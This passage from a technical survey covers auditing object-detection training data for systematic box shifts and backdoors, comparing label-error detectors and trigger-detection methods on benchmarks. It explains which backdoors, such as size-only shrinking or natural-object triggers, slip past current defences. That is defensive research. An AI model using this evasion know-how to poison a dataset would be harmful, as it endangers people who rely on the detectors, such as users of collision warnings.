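Early tests used mostly artificial errors and gave good results. Schubert and colleagues took clear daytime images from BDD100K, a driving dataset, and deleted 5% of the labels, changed the class of 5%, moved 5% and transferred 5% to the wrong image. They moved the boxes in random directions, keeping an IoU of 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals. With a detector trained on unaltered labels, loss inspection ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen false alarm about 96% of the time.

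They also reviewed the 200 most suspicious boxes in each of four real datasets: BDD100K, KITTI, COCO and Pascal VOC. They found 203 errors in total, but only 37 were misplaced boxes, and none of those were in Pascal VOC. The method found more errors when they restricted it to missing labels, with 125 in COCO and 175 in Pascal VOC.

ObjectLab was more successful on COCO as a whole. Of the 100 training images with the lowest ObjectLab scores, 71 had a labelling error. When Tkachenko and colleagues instead ranked the images by the detector's mAP on each one, only 22 of the top 100 had one.

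The learned error detector found 85% of the artificial errors in Pascal VOC, and 42% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Loss inspection found 24%, with a precision of 21%. According to the 2025 study, its detector may have had an advantage because the same program made the training and test errors. On 200 randomly chosen images with their real labels, precision was 19% for Pascal VOC and 41% for COCO.

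In August 2025, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reported a harder test, on KITTI's pedestrian labels. The test used REC✓D, a new procedure in which several people review each suspected error. In the 1,497 images that annotators had relabelled, KITTI's labels contained 330 errors on pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels high and whom most annotators clearly recognised. About a third of these errors were badly fitting boxes, and the rest were missing boxes.

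Before any ranking, the YOLOX detector's predictions covered only 186 of the 330 errors, and Cascade R-CNN's covered 260. Someone who reviewed every YOLOX prediction would still have missed 44% of the errors. When the researchers also counted smaller and less certain pedestrians, up to 66% went undetected. The detectors rarely predicted small objects, and no ranking method can recover an object that the detector didn't propose.

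The more elaborate rankings added little. YOLOX with MetaDetect, a small model that estimates whether each prediction is correct, was the only combination that consistently beat its own detector's confidence scores. ObjectLab did much worse, and the researchers suspect this was because they had changed it to score every prediction.

### The 2026 benchmark and misaligned boxes

In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues extended the comparison to four datasets, using the real errors their re-annotation had revealed. Most methods used predictions from Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, but loss inspection needs a two-stage detector, so it used Cascade R-CNN. The simplest method took every prediction with an IoU below 0.5 with all labels of its class and ranked these predictions by confidence. The table gives each method's best F1 score in per cent, first under the loose criterion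 for errors and then under the strict one, which counts only larger objects with a clear class.

| Method | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 44 / 34 | 59 / 29 | 44 / 30 | 34 / 29 |
| MetaDetect | 31 / 35 | 24 / 41 | 36 / 31 | 28 / 26 |
| ObjectLab, adapted | 31 / 24 | 37 / 25 | 26 / 22 | 30 / 24 |
| Loss inspection | 19 / 15 | 23 / 7 | 10 / 9 | 26 / 16 |

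Plain confidence was best on every dataset under the loose criterion. Under the strict criterion, MetaDetect was slightly better on COCO and Pascal VOC and much better on KITTI.

These scores combine all kinds of error, and Penquitt and colleagues give no separate score for misaligned boxes. Under the loose criterion, most errors are missing boxes, so those scores mostly measure how well the methods find unlabelled objects. Under the strict criterion, misaligned boxes outnumber missing ones on COCO (3,497 to 2,685), KITTI (2,174 to 961) and Pascal VOC (1,290 to 761), but not on Cityscapes (1,318 to 2,229).

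On COCO, MetaDetect found 37% of the 6,280 strict errors, or about 2,320. Even if all of these were misaligned boxes, it would have missed about a third of the 3,497 misaligned boxes, and the true share could be much higher.

On KITTI, misaligned boxes rise from 23% of the errors under the loose criterion to 60% under the strict one, while the F1 score for plain confidence falls from 59 to 29. The strict criterion also leaves far fewer errors among the same predictions, which lowers precision regardless of the kind of error. The drop in F1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that misaligned boxes are harder to find.

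The benchmark is even less informative about small shifts, because its definition of a misaligned box excludes them. Three of the four methods in the table also start only from predictions whose IoU with every label of their class is below 0.5. If someone shrank the label of a car 20 metres away by the ShrinkBox rule, a perfect predicted box would have an IoU of 0.64 with that label, and these methods would never consider it. Loss inspection and the original ObjectLab placement score have no such cut-off, so they suit this task better than the table suggests.

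### When every label has the same shift

An overall shift can reverse the ranking. Once a detector has learned the shift $s$, $s$ cancels out when a shifted label is compared with the prediction, just as it does in a benchmark score. A correct label now looks wrong because its residual (the label's edge position minus the prediction's) is $\varepsilon-e-s$, where $\varepsilon$ is the label's random error and $e$ is the detector's own error.

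Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 labels have their left edge 4 pixels too far left, and one careful annotator drew the other 200 correctly. If nothing in the images shows who drew which box, a detector trained with squared error learns a shift of 3.92 pixels. If the random label errors and the detector's errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 2 pixels, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.83 pixels. An auditor who flags every label whose left edge differs from the detector's by more than twice that amount would flag about 27% of the correct labels and only 5% of the shifted ones. Replacing the flagged labels with the detector's boxes would then make some of the correct labels wrong.

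Brodley and Friedl warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) that a high score on held-out examples may only mean that the model has fitted a systematic error in all the labels. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed something similar with boxes. Their detectors usually placed the box well when they found an object, except in classes whose labeled boxes were badly placed.

### When the shift depends on the scene

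Cross-validation prevents a detector from memorising a particular label, but not from learning a rule that applies to many labels. Suppose a dataset has 500 taxis and all their boxes are 6 pixels too narrow. With five random folds, each training set has about 400 taxis and the other 100 are held out. The detector learns from the 400 to draw narrow boxes around taxis, so its boxes for the other 100 are also 6 pixels too narrow. The residuals therefore average zero, and no taxi stands out in the ranking.

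If only half of the taxi labels are 6 pixels too narrow and nothing in the image distinguishes them, a detector trained with squared error learns to predict boxes 3 pixels too narrow for every taxi. The altered labels are then 3 pixels narrower than the predictions and the correct ones 3 pixels wider, so both look equally suspicious. The average difference between labels and predictions for the group is again zero.

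Wrong class names behave the same way. Schubert and colleagues proved that loss separates wrong names from correct ones, but their proof assumes that the wrong names are random. If a share $p_F$ of labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other $C-1$ classes, a detector that has learned these frequencies exactly has losses of

$$-\ln(1-p_F)\ \text{for a correct name},\qquad -\ln\frac{p_F}{C-1}\ \text{for a wrong one}$$

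With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, the loss is 0.22 on correct labels and 3.8 on wrong ones, so the two are easy to tell apart. Now suppose someone labels 60% of the people under umbrellas "stop sign". A detector that recognises people under umbrellas gives "stop sign" a probability of 60% for them, so the false labels have a lower loss (0.51) than the correct ones (0.92). If all the labels on these people are false, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack, the loss on each approaches zero.

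Experiments with text support this reasoning. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that people's labelling errors depend on the content of the text, so models can learn them. In its harder tests, accuracy seemed to rise with the amount of label error when the test labels also contained errors, but it fell when the test labels were clean.

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) offers a closer parallel to a conditional shift. The researchers picked a word that appeared in 10% of a set of reviews and labeled all those reviews negative, which raised one classifier's validation error from 0.14 to 0.24. They report that their program, PSI, identified the planted errors. With another classifier, reversing the labels that PSI suggested reduced the validation error by 0.05, although not every suggestion was a real error. Because the planted errors raised the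 validation error, the validation labels apparently didn't share them, but an auditor can't assume that the validation labels in a suspect dataset are free of the errors in its training labels.

### Training the checking model on other labels

The most direct remedy is to train the checking model on labels that don't contain the error. In Schubert and colleagues' BDD100K test, the best F1 score was 57% when they trained the detector on the original labels. It fell to 36% when they added errors of the same kinds to a fifth of the training labels. For a larger detector, it fell from 55% to 28%. Consistent errors could do more damage than these random ones, many of which should have averaged out in training.

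The larger detector lost more, and the smallest detectors in the ShrinkBox study were the slowest to learn the false association. If an auditor has to train on the suspect labels, a small model may therefore be better, though nobody seems to have tested this on shifted boxes.

Choosing the folds by source can also help. If the auditor suspects one annotator, the checking model can train on everyone else's boxes and then predict boxes for that annotator's images. The same works for a batch, a camera or a supplier. The model can't learn a shift that is confined to the group left out. This doesn't help with a trigger spread over all annotators, unless the auditor already knows the trigger and can leave out every image that contains it.

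### Using a model trained elsewhere

A detector trained on other data avoids the problem if its training labels don't have the same error. For the 2026 benchmark, Penquitt and colleagues ranked suspect labels by confidence twice, once with Grounding DINO and once with a Cascade R-CNN trained on each dataset's own labels. The table gives each detector's mAP on the original labels and the AP of its list of suspected errors under the loose criterion.

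| Dataset | Grounding DINO, mAP | Cascade R-CNN, mAP | Grounding DINO, AP for errors | Cascade R-CNN, AP for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 46.9 | 20.3 | 38.2 | 13.5 |
| KITTI | 25.2 | 54.3 | 59.7 | 20.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 74.9 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 3.4 |
| Cityscapes | 33.1 | 30.3 | 23.4 | 23.7 |

On COCO and Pascal VOC, Cascade R-CNN was a much weaker detector, so these rows are weak evidence about where a model should be trained. KITTI is more informative, because there Cascade R-CNN agreed with the original labels more than twice as well as Grounding DINO did. Yet its list of suspected label errors was only a third as good, probably because it had learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators.

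Most of those KITTI errors were missing boxes. Under the strict criterion, where most errors were misaligned boxes, Grounding DINO still did better, with an AP of 17.8 against 11.4. The difference was larger with MetaDetect's ranking, at 28.5 against 11.6. This is reasonable evidence for using an outside model to find badly placed boxes, but the benchmark didn't test boxes that are only slightly off.

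Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can also provide an outside check on labels. *ClipGrader* (2025) fine-tuned one such model, CLIP, to grade box quality. Many of its disagreements with COCO's labels turned out to be labelling errors or ambiguous cases. It can't find missing boxes, and a model trained on COCO to recognise good boxes may also learn any consistent habit of COCO's annotators. *AutoVDC* (2025) also uses vision-language models to find faulty labels, but lets the user swap models, so an auditor could check whether several models disagree with the labels in the same direction.

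Disagreement with such a model is weak evidence about any one label. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) examined cases where models seemed to box the wrong object. Among the items the researchers rechecked, the label was faulty in about a third of these cases. With one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 81% of the wrong-object boxes covered another labelled object, so the model had often just boxed a neighbour. An auditor should discard mismatches where the model boxed another labelled object before measuring any shift.

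Retraining can also destroy an outside model's independence. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool in which a detector proposes boxes, a person corrects them and a separate program flags doubtful ones. The models learn from the corrected labels before the next round. If the reviewers regularly leave boxes slightly too large, both the detector and the flagging program could learn to treat large boxes as normal. Keeping one model fixed throughout the project would make this drift measurable.

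### Averaging the residuals

A shift of a few pixels doesn't stand out in a single label, so the auditor can average the signed residuals over groups of labels, as they would with boxes that people have redrawn.

This works less well the more of the shift the model has learned. If it has learned a share $\lambda$ of a shift $s$, the group's average residual is $(1-\lambda)s$. The table gives the number of boxes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the shift in the taxi boxes that are 6 pixels too narrow, assuming the residuals have a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

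| Share of the shift learned | Average residual | Boxes needed, one group tested | Boxes needed, 1,000 groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 pixels | 2 | 6 |
| Half | 3 pixels | 8 | 24 |
| 90% | 0.6 pixels | about 200 | about 600 |
| All | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

An auditor who already suspected taxis could detect the shift with 500 of them, even using a model that had learned 90% of it. But 500 would be too few if taxis were one of 1,000 groups being tested. An outside model hasn't learned the shift, but people would still need to redraw the boxes for a few dozen taxis to rule out a bias in the model itself.

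The auditor can also run a model trained on the suspect labels and an outside model on the same images, then average the difference between their boxes. This average estimates the shift that the first model has learned, plus any other systematic difference in how the two models place boxes. The method also works on new images that have no labels.

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a small conditional shift in bounding boxes. The artificial errors in existing tests were random, the real ones were mostly large, and the evaluations counted how many individual errors were found instead of measuring the average error of a group. An auditor can partly fill this gap by planting a known shift in a copy of the labels, such as narrowing the boxes of one class by 5%, and repeating the procedure, including any training. If the analysis misses the planted shift, finding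 nothing in the original labels is only weak evidence that they contain no similar shift.

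## Looking for a trigger in the images and in the trained model

If the false labels of a backdoor are too few or too plausible to find, an auditor can search for its trigger instead. They can look for inserted patterns in the training images, look for an input that makes the trained detector misbehave, or check each new image once the detector is in use. These searches work fairly well when the trigger is a small patch that makes the detector misclassify or miss an object. They are much weaker if the backdoor only changes box sizes or if its trigger is an ordinary part of the scene.

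Most of the studies report AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad example (a patched image or a backdoored model) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Inserted patterns in the training images

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It tends to rebuild ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patterns badly, so a badly rebuilt spot may be an inserted patch. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check training images. It rebuilds each image at 320 by 320 pixels and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and records the highest average error inside the window. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared with those from a set of clean images.

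The auditor needs some clean images from the same field, but not the labels or a trained detector. For a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles, 99 clean images were enough. The autoencoder can be trained on other data, and Liezenga and colleagues trained theirs only on COCO.

They tested the method on a version of Chan and colleagues' attack that renames every object in an image. The patch was a colourful, slightly transparent square of 25 by 25 pixels, placed at random. AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on Pascal VOC and 0.941 on the vehicle dataset. The window was exactly the size of the patch, and their COCO results for other patch sizes show that this helped.

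| Patch width | AUROC, 25-pixel window | AUROC, window as wide as the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 15 pixels | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 20 pixels | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 25 pixels | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 40 pixels | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An auditor who doesn't know the patch size should therefore try several windows. Resizing can also shrink a patch below the detectable range. ShrinkBox's Pokéball was 40% as high as the car's box, or 20 pixels on a car 50 pixels high. KITTI's images are about 1,240 pixels wide and 375 high, so resizing one to a 320-pixel square would shrink that Pokéball to about 5 pixels wide and 17 high. Cutting large images into full-resolution tiles avoids this.

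Half of the test images contained a patch, a far higher share than an auditor should expect. Suppose the program finds 95% of patched images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, in line with the 95% accuracy that Liezenga and colleagues report for Pascal VOC. If 200 of 10,000 images have a patch, it flags 190 of them along with 490 clean images, so 28% of the flagged images have a patch. A person can still check all 680 flagged images, since a pasted patch is quick to recognise.

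Anomaly detectors from factory inspection did much worse. Three scored about 0.5 on COCO and a fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.64. They were designed for pictures of nearly identical products, whereas COCO's scenes have little in common.

Filters built for classification data can't be applied directly to detection data either. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two well-known filters, compare a network's internal features across all training images with the same label and look for an odd subgroup. A detection image has many labels, so an auditor would have to crop every box and treat the crops as separate images. This might reveal renamed objects that carry a patch, but a deleted box leaves nothing to crop, and a patch in the corner of the image lies outside most crops. Liezenga and colleagues didn't test these two filters.

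Related filters that check new images instead of training data have been tested directly on object detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, adapted four of them from classification to detection. The filters' average AUROC was mostly between 0.46 and 0.60, close to guessing.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

An auditor who has the trained detector can try to work out what would set off its backdoor. In trigger inversion, a program pastes a patch on clean images and adjusts the patch step by step to push the model towards a wrong answer. If a small patch reliably produces the same wrong answer, the model probably has a backdoor.

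Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it on images. It is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing.

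Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation on detectors. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs of a true class and a false one, and the program would have to search for a patch for each pair. A detector also produces thousands of candidate boxes per image, and a trigger doesn't affect most of them. In one backdoored model that Shen, Cheng and colleagues examined in *Django* (2023), 84 candidate boxes surrounded an object and the real trigger changed only about ten of them. If the program weights all 84 equally, the unaffected boxes dominate the search and the program finds no working patch.

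Django first runs the model on clean images of each class and keeps only the class pairs where many candidate boxes already lean towards the other class. On COCO, this left an average of 93 pairs. It then adjusts a patch for each remaining pair, giving the most weight to boxes that are close to changing class and less to those that have already changed. A patch that changes the predicted class in most of the images is evidence of a backdoor. The auditor needs full access to the model's parameters and about ten clean images per class.

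Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models, 100 of them clean. The triggers in the other 68 were polygons that made the model misclassify an object or fail to detect it. Django's average AUROC was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for older methods adapted from classification. It missed a backdoor in a model that had learned to give the false class a confidence of only 0.51.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, also covers backdoors that add or move boxes. It works in three stages:

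1. The program pastes random patches on or near clean objects and selects the five class pairs with the strongest reaction.
2. For each pair, it adjusts the patch's colours and outline, at first for all nearby candidate boxes and later mainly for those that respond.
3. It reports a backdoor if the patch works on at least 60% of the images with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The confidence requirement is needed because a patch can fool a clean detector too. On one clean model, the program found a patch that changed an object's class in 60% of cases, probably because the two signs were similar and the patch hid part of one. Like Django, ODSCAN needs the model's parameters, and it usually uses 20 clean images per class. In TrojAI's February 2023 round, a scan took about seven minutes and ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next best entry and 0.694 for the best result from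 weight analysis.

In its TrojAI tests, ODSCAN detected all 15 models whose trigger moved a box. It treats a moved box as two changes of class. The candidate box on the object becomes "background", and another candidate at the new position changes from background to the object's class. This works because a TrojAI trigger moves a box by the box's own width or height, so the old and new positions belong to different candidates.

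### Counting predictions before duplicates are removed

An object detector generates many candidate boxes, then removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a program that examines the candidates before this step. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, discards candidates with a confidence below 0.0005 and calculates each class's share of the rest. These shares stay close to the class shares in the training labels if the detector is clean, but differ more if it has a backdoor, even when no trigger is present.

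The program measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_c$ is the predicted share of class $c$, $q_c$ its share of the training labels and $m_c$ the average of the two, this is

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

The auditor needs the unfiltered predictions, the class counts of the training data and a small set of clean images, but not the model's parameters.

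Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models, 72 of them clean. In the rest, the triggers affected whole scenes by renaming every object, hiding objects or filling the image with false ones. DistScan's average accuracy was 97%, which is somewhat optimistic because they chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the same models. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. On 360 further models, some with attacks on single objects, AUROC averaged 0.87.

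The 216 backdoored models were also easy cases, because Wang and colleagues kept only those whose mAP at the 0.50 IoU threshold fell below 0.05 on triggered images. The backdoor therefore made nearly all of the detector's output wrong on those images. The method's accuracy also depends on its settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, it was 95% with cropped pictures of single objects but 69% with ordinary photographs.

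ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 backdoored models. A third of them had Chan and colleagues' backdoor that renames every object, which Cheng and colleagues had reported ODSCAN could detect with 95% to 100% accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had trained their detectors on synthetic street scenes with traffic signs, while Wang and colleagues used COCO and Pascal VOC. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to ODSCAN's assumptions about the trigger, including the trigger's colouring, and to its search for one particular pair of classes. Neither study explains the whole discrepancy, so an auditor shouldn't put much trust in a clean ODSCAN result unless the model resembles those ODSCAN has worked on.

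### Checking images as they arrive

Some defences examine each image the model receives rather than the model itself. Chan and colleagues proposed one, Detector Cleanse, alongside their attacks. It overlays features from clean images on each detected object and measures how uncertain the class prediction becomes, because a trigger can make this uncertainty abnormal. According to Liezenga and colleagues, its best accuracy on Pascal VOC was 83%. In Zhang and colleagues' broader tests, its average AUROC was only about 0.63 to 0.66, and they point out that Detector Cleanse requires details of the attack that an auditor wouldn't normally have.

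Zhang and colleagues' own method, TRACE, changes an image in two ways. First, it faintly blends in a series of unrelated backgrounds and records how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Detectors rely partly on surroundings, so a banana's confidence score may drop when the plants around it are less visible. A trigger that the detector reports as an object keeps almost the same score whatever the background. Some real objects, such as stop signs, also have very stable scores, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

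The second change is meant to find triggers that hide objects. The program pastes a small stop sign at many positions and records the detector's confidence in the sign at each one. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost anywhere. Near such a trigger, confidence drops sharply, but it recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger may also make a hidden object reappear. The final score rises if confidence varies little in the first test or a lot in the second.

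TRACE needs only the detector's normal output and some public pictures. With the recommended settings, it runs the detector about 80 times per image. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on 42 models, and the average AUROC was 0.897. An attacker who knew the method and controlled the training could reduce the AUROC to about 0.6, but this also lowered the attack success rate to between 58% and 73%. Someone who only supplies labels can't alter training in this way.

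*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the image. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model repairs the copies, and the detector runs on all of them. The program then groups overlapping boxes of the same class, discards groups with too few members and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group. Real objects should reappear in most copies, while the effects of a trigger should vary from copy to copy.

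Like TRACE, it needs only the detector's normal output. Zeng and colleagues tested it with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and Pascal VOC. The table gives the range of attack success rates across these combinations for two triggers, a chessboard pattern and a picture of a Pokéball.

| Effect of the trigger | Chessboard, no defence | Chessboard, with ODPure | Pokéball, no defence | Pokéball, with ODPure |
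|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 88–95% | 2–17% | 91–96% | 20–46% |
| Object disappears | 69–100% | 19–28% | 58–100% | 18–35% |
| False object appears | 65–100% | 0% | 97–100% | 7–29% |

The Pokéball was generally harder to remove. Zeng and colleagues had expected that a picture of a real object might be harder to remove, because the restoration model could restore it along with the rest of the image.

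The ODPure paper also compares its method with ZIP, a similar method from classification. Against the wrong-class attack on COCO, ZIP reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% but left YOLOv5 with an mAP of only 30.6 at the 0.50 threshold. ODPure achieved 1.5% and 52.0, close to the model's normal mAP of 52.8. A detector needs sharp edges to place its boxes, whereas a classifier can still label a blurred image correctly. ODPure's main drawback is probably speed, since 45 repairs per image may take too long for a collision warning.

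### When only the size of the box changes

Most of these methods look for changes in an object's class or confidence. A backdoor like ShrinkBox does not change the class and need not change the confidence much.

Django and ODSCAN adjust a patch until the model assigns a different class, so the optimization has no target when the class stays the same. ODSCAN's success with moved boxes is of little help against ShrinkBox. ODSCAN treats candidate boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 as belonging to the same object, and the box in ShrinkBox's printed example has an IoU of 0.66 with the correct box. With that much overlap, the object never becomes "background" and no second object appears.

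DistScan would probably miss the change as well, because shrinking a box adds no predictions and changes no predicted class. Wang and colleagues ignored the position and size of boxes, arguing that there is no natural reference for them. This makes sense for someone who has only the model and some class counts, but an auditor with trusted labels has a reference.

TRACE might detect an unusually stable confidence score if the trigger changes confidence as a side effect. But the detector still has to recognise the car, so its score should vary with the background much as usual. Covering the Pokéball with a stop sign might restore the box to its proper size, but TRACE doesn't measure box size.

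ODPure could reduce the harm without revealing the backdoor. If the damage destroys the trigger in some copies, the detector will draw full-sized boxes in those and shrunken ones in the rest. The distance that ODPure uses to group boxes is

$$d=1-\mathrm{IoU}+\text{distance between centres}$$

with the second term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two boxes with the same centre and an IoU of 0.66, $d$ is 0.34. That is below ODPure's limit of 0.5, so both boxes join the same group and only the more confident one survives. This could be either of them. An auditor could keep all the boxes and check whether their heights fall into two clusters, but Zeng and colleagues measured only accuracy and attack success.

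AutoDetect is the exception. It doesn't use the labels or a detector, so it works the same way whether an attacker shrank a box or renamed it. If there is a visible patch of a suitable size, searching the training images is the best of these methods against a size-only backdoor. The search also shows the auditor which boxes to redraw.

### When no image was altered

Searching images for inserted patches won't reveal an attack that changed only the labels. Liezenga and colleagues themselves expect AutoDetect to do badly against attacks without patches.

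Trigger inversion can still work, because a program can sometimes draw a patch that resembles the triggering object. Cheng and colleagues trained 40 detectors with label-only backdoors. When two kinds of object appeared together, these detectors either changed one object's class or reported an object that wasn't there. ODSCAN found 39 of the 40 and raised no false alarms on clean models. In much smaller tests, with five clean and five backdoored models each, Django scored 0.8 on label-only backdoors that create false objects and 0.9 on a related attack that combines existing objects.

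These results may not apply to everyday scenes. Cheng and colleagues used synthetic pictures of traffic signs, and the signs are flat and uniform, so they are easy to imitate with a patch. Umbrellas vary in shape, and in CIS-BA an umbrella triggers the backdoor only when it is directly above a person. Some backdoors that respond to a relation between objects have evaded several defences that examine the trained model or its inputs.

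TRACE also had some success detecting label-only backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on detectors that miss an object when two others appear together. This was usually lower than its AUROC for attacks that use a patch. Zhang and colleagues tested only the version of this attack that makes objects disappear.

DistScan has two problems with a rare natural trigger. The first is that the backdoor changes few of the predictions on a random sample of clean images, because the arrangement that triggers CIS-BA is rare in COCO. The divergence also shrinks faster than the change in predictions. With two equally common classes, reducing the shift from 10 percentage points to 1 reduces the divergence from 0.005 to 0.00005.

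The second problem arises if the auditor takes the reference class counts from the tampered file. These counts include the false labels that the model learned from, so part of the difference cancels out. Counts from an earlier version of the labels avoid this.

ODPure seems poorly suited to natural triggers, although Zeng and colleagues didn't test any that were already part of the scene. Its restoration step is supposed to preserve real objects, which here include the trigger. If ODPure rebuilds the umbrella correctly in most of the copies, the backdoor will activate in those copies and the wrong answer will win the vote.

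### Measuring box size directly

The obvious alternative is to change an image in a controlled way and measure what happens to the box. The auditor runs two detectors with the same design, one trained on the suspect labels and the other on trusted labels that follow the same annotation rules. Both process each test image twice, with and without a candidate trigger. For each object, the auditor then calculates

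$$\Delta=\ln\frac{h_S^{\text{with}}}{h_S^{\text{without}}}-\ln\frac{h_T^{\text{with}}}{h_T^{\text{without}}}$$

where $h$ is the height of the predicted box, $S$ is the suspect model and $T$ the trusted one. A negative value means that the candidate shrinks the suspect model's boxes more than the trusted model's. The same calculation works for width, and for the position of a box if the auditor compares signed distances instead of ratios.

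Suppose adding a pattern shortens the suspect model's box from 100 to 81 pixels and the trusted model's from 100 to 98. Then $\Delta$ is −0.19, so the suspect model's box is 17% shorter than if it had shrunk in the same proportion as the trusted model's. The trusted model is needed for comparison because a pasted object can change the correct box. For example, an umbrella that hides someone's head shortens the visible part of the person, and a well-trained detector should predict a shorter box.

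Candidate triggers can come from AutoDetect, which may find a recurring patch in the training images, or from ODSCAN, which may reconstruct one from the model. A program could also adjust a patch to make the suspect model's boxes as small as possible, as Django and ODSCAN adjust one to change the class. Some patches probably shrink a clean detector's boxes too, so finding one would be evidence of a backdoor only if the same search failed on the trusted model.

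To test for natural triggers, the auditor can paste cut-out objects into photographs. If the suspected trigger is an umbrella above a person, they would add an umbrella above people in photographs and measure each person's predicted box, then repeat the test with the umbrella to one side. If the box shrinks only when the umbrella is above the person, the trigger depends on the umbrella's position and not just its presence. The auditor should also paint out umbrellas in real photographs and check whether the box grows, because pasted objects often have the wrong lighting or hard edges, and a backdoor learned from real scenes may not respond to them.

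The test needs few objects per candidate pattern, because each object is compared with itself. Suppose $\Delta$ normally varies between objects with a standard deviation of 5%, and the trigger shrinks boxes by 8%, as ShrinkBox does for a car 60 metres away. By the sample-size formula used for redrawn boxes, testing one pattern takes four objects, and testing 1,000 patterns takes ten objects per pattern. If the trigger works on only a third of the objects, the average effect falls to 2.7%, and each of the 1,000 patterns needs at least 85 objects.

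Testing scenes takes more computation but is still feasible. Testing all 32,000 combinations of two COCO classes and a relative position would need about 13 objects per combination. With two models, that is 832,000 detector runs, which would take less than five hours at 50 images per second. A clean result would apply only to the arrangements tested.

Larger models learned ShrinkBox's false association more readily, so an auditor who has to train the suspect model should use a medium or large one for this test. A small model may still be better for ranking suspect labels.

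The papers on AutoDetect, Django, ODSCAN, DistScan, TRACE and ODPure don't evaluate such a test. The nearest result is the ShrinkBox study's measurement of box heights on triggered cars. It shows that the effect is easy to measure once someone knows the trigger, but Shahzad and colleagues didn't have to find the trigger among thousands of candidates. Before relying on the test, an auditor should try it on a detector trained with a known conditional shift and count how many clean detectors it wrongly flags.

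## Correcting the labels and checking the correction

An auditor who has confirmed a shift should save a copy of the labels and their edit history before changing anything, because the repair will overwrite evidence of the cause. The cause doesn't affect what the corrected boxes will be, but it determines what else the auditor has to do. If a conversion script moved the boxes, fixing the script solves the problem, but if a person moved them on purpose, the auditor also has to check everything else that person supplied, including any test labels.

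### Accident or tampering

The strongest sign of tampering is an error that appears only under a condition with no innocent explanation. An annotator may draw boxes too tightly at night because the edges of cars are hard to see. An annotator who does this only for cars with a particular sticker, and boxes the other cars in those images correctly, is much harder to explain.

A motive is weaker evidence that a labelling error was deliberate, because almost any error harms somebody and a motive is therefore easy to think of afterwards. For example, someone might gain if a competitor's collision warning came too late.

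The edit history can be more useful, especially if one account made all the changes in bulk after reviewers approved the boxes. But Zhou and colleagues link box errors to the individual annotator rather than to the image, so a shift confined to one person's work could also come from ordinary habit. The auditor can test the innocent explanations directly. For example, if rerunning the conversion script reproduces the shift to the pixel, there is no need to assume an attacker.

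Statistics alone can't settle the matter. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{tampering}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{tampering})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{tampering})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

If a careless annotator and an attacker would produce the same boxes, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the measurement doesn't change the odds. Measuring more boxes makes it more certain that the shift exists, but doesn't help identify its cause. Other evidence can change the odds. Suppose the auditor thinks an accident is 1,000 times more likely than tampering, then finds an edit pattern that is 50 times more likely under tampering. The odds of tampering are now 1 to 20, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation.

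Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about how the training data are structured. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A trained model's reaction to a trigger doesn't prove that there was an attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

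### Subtracting, redrawing or dropping

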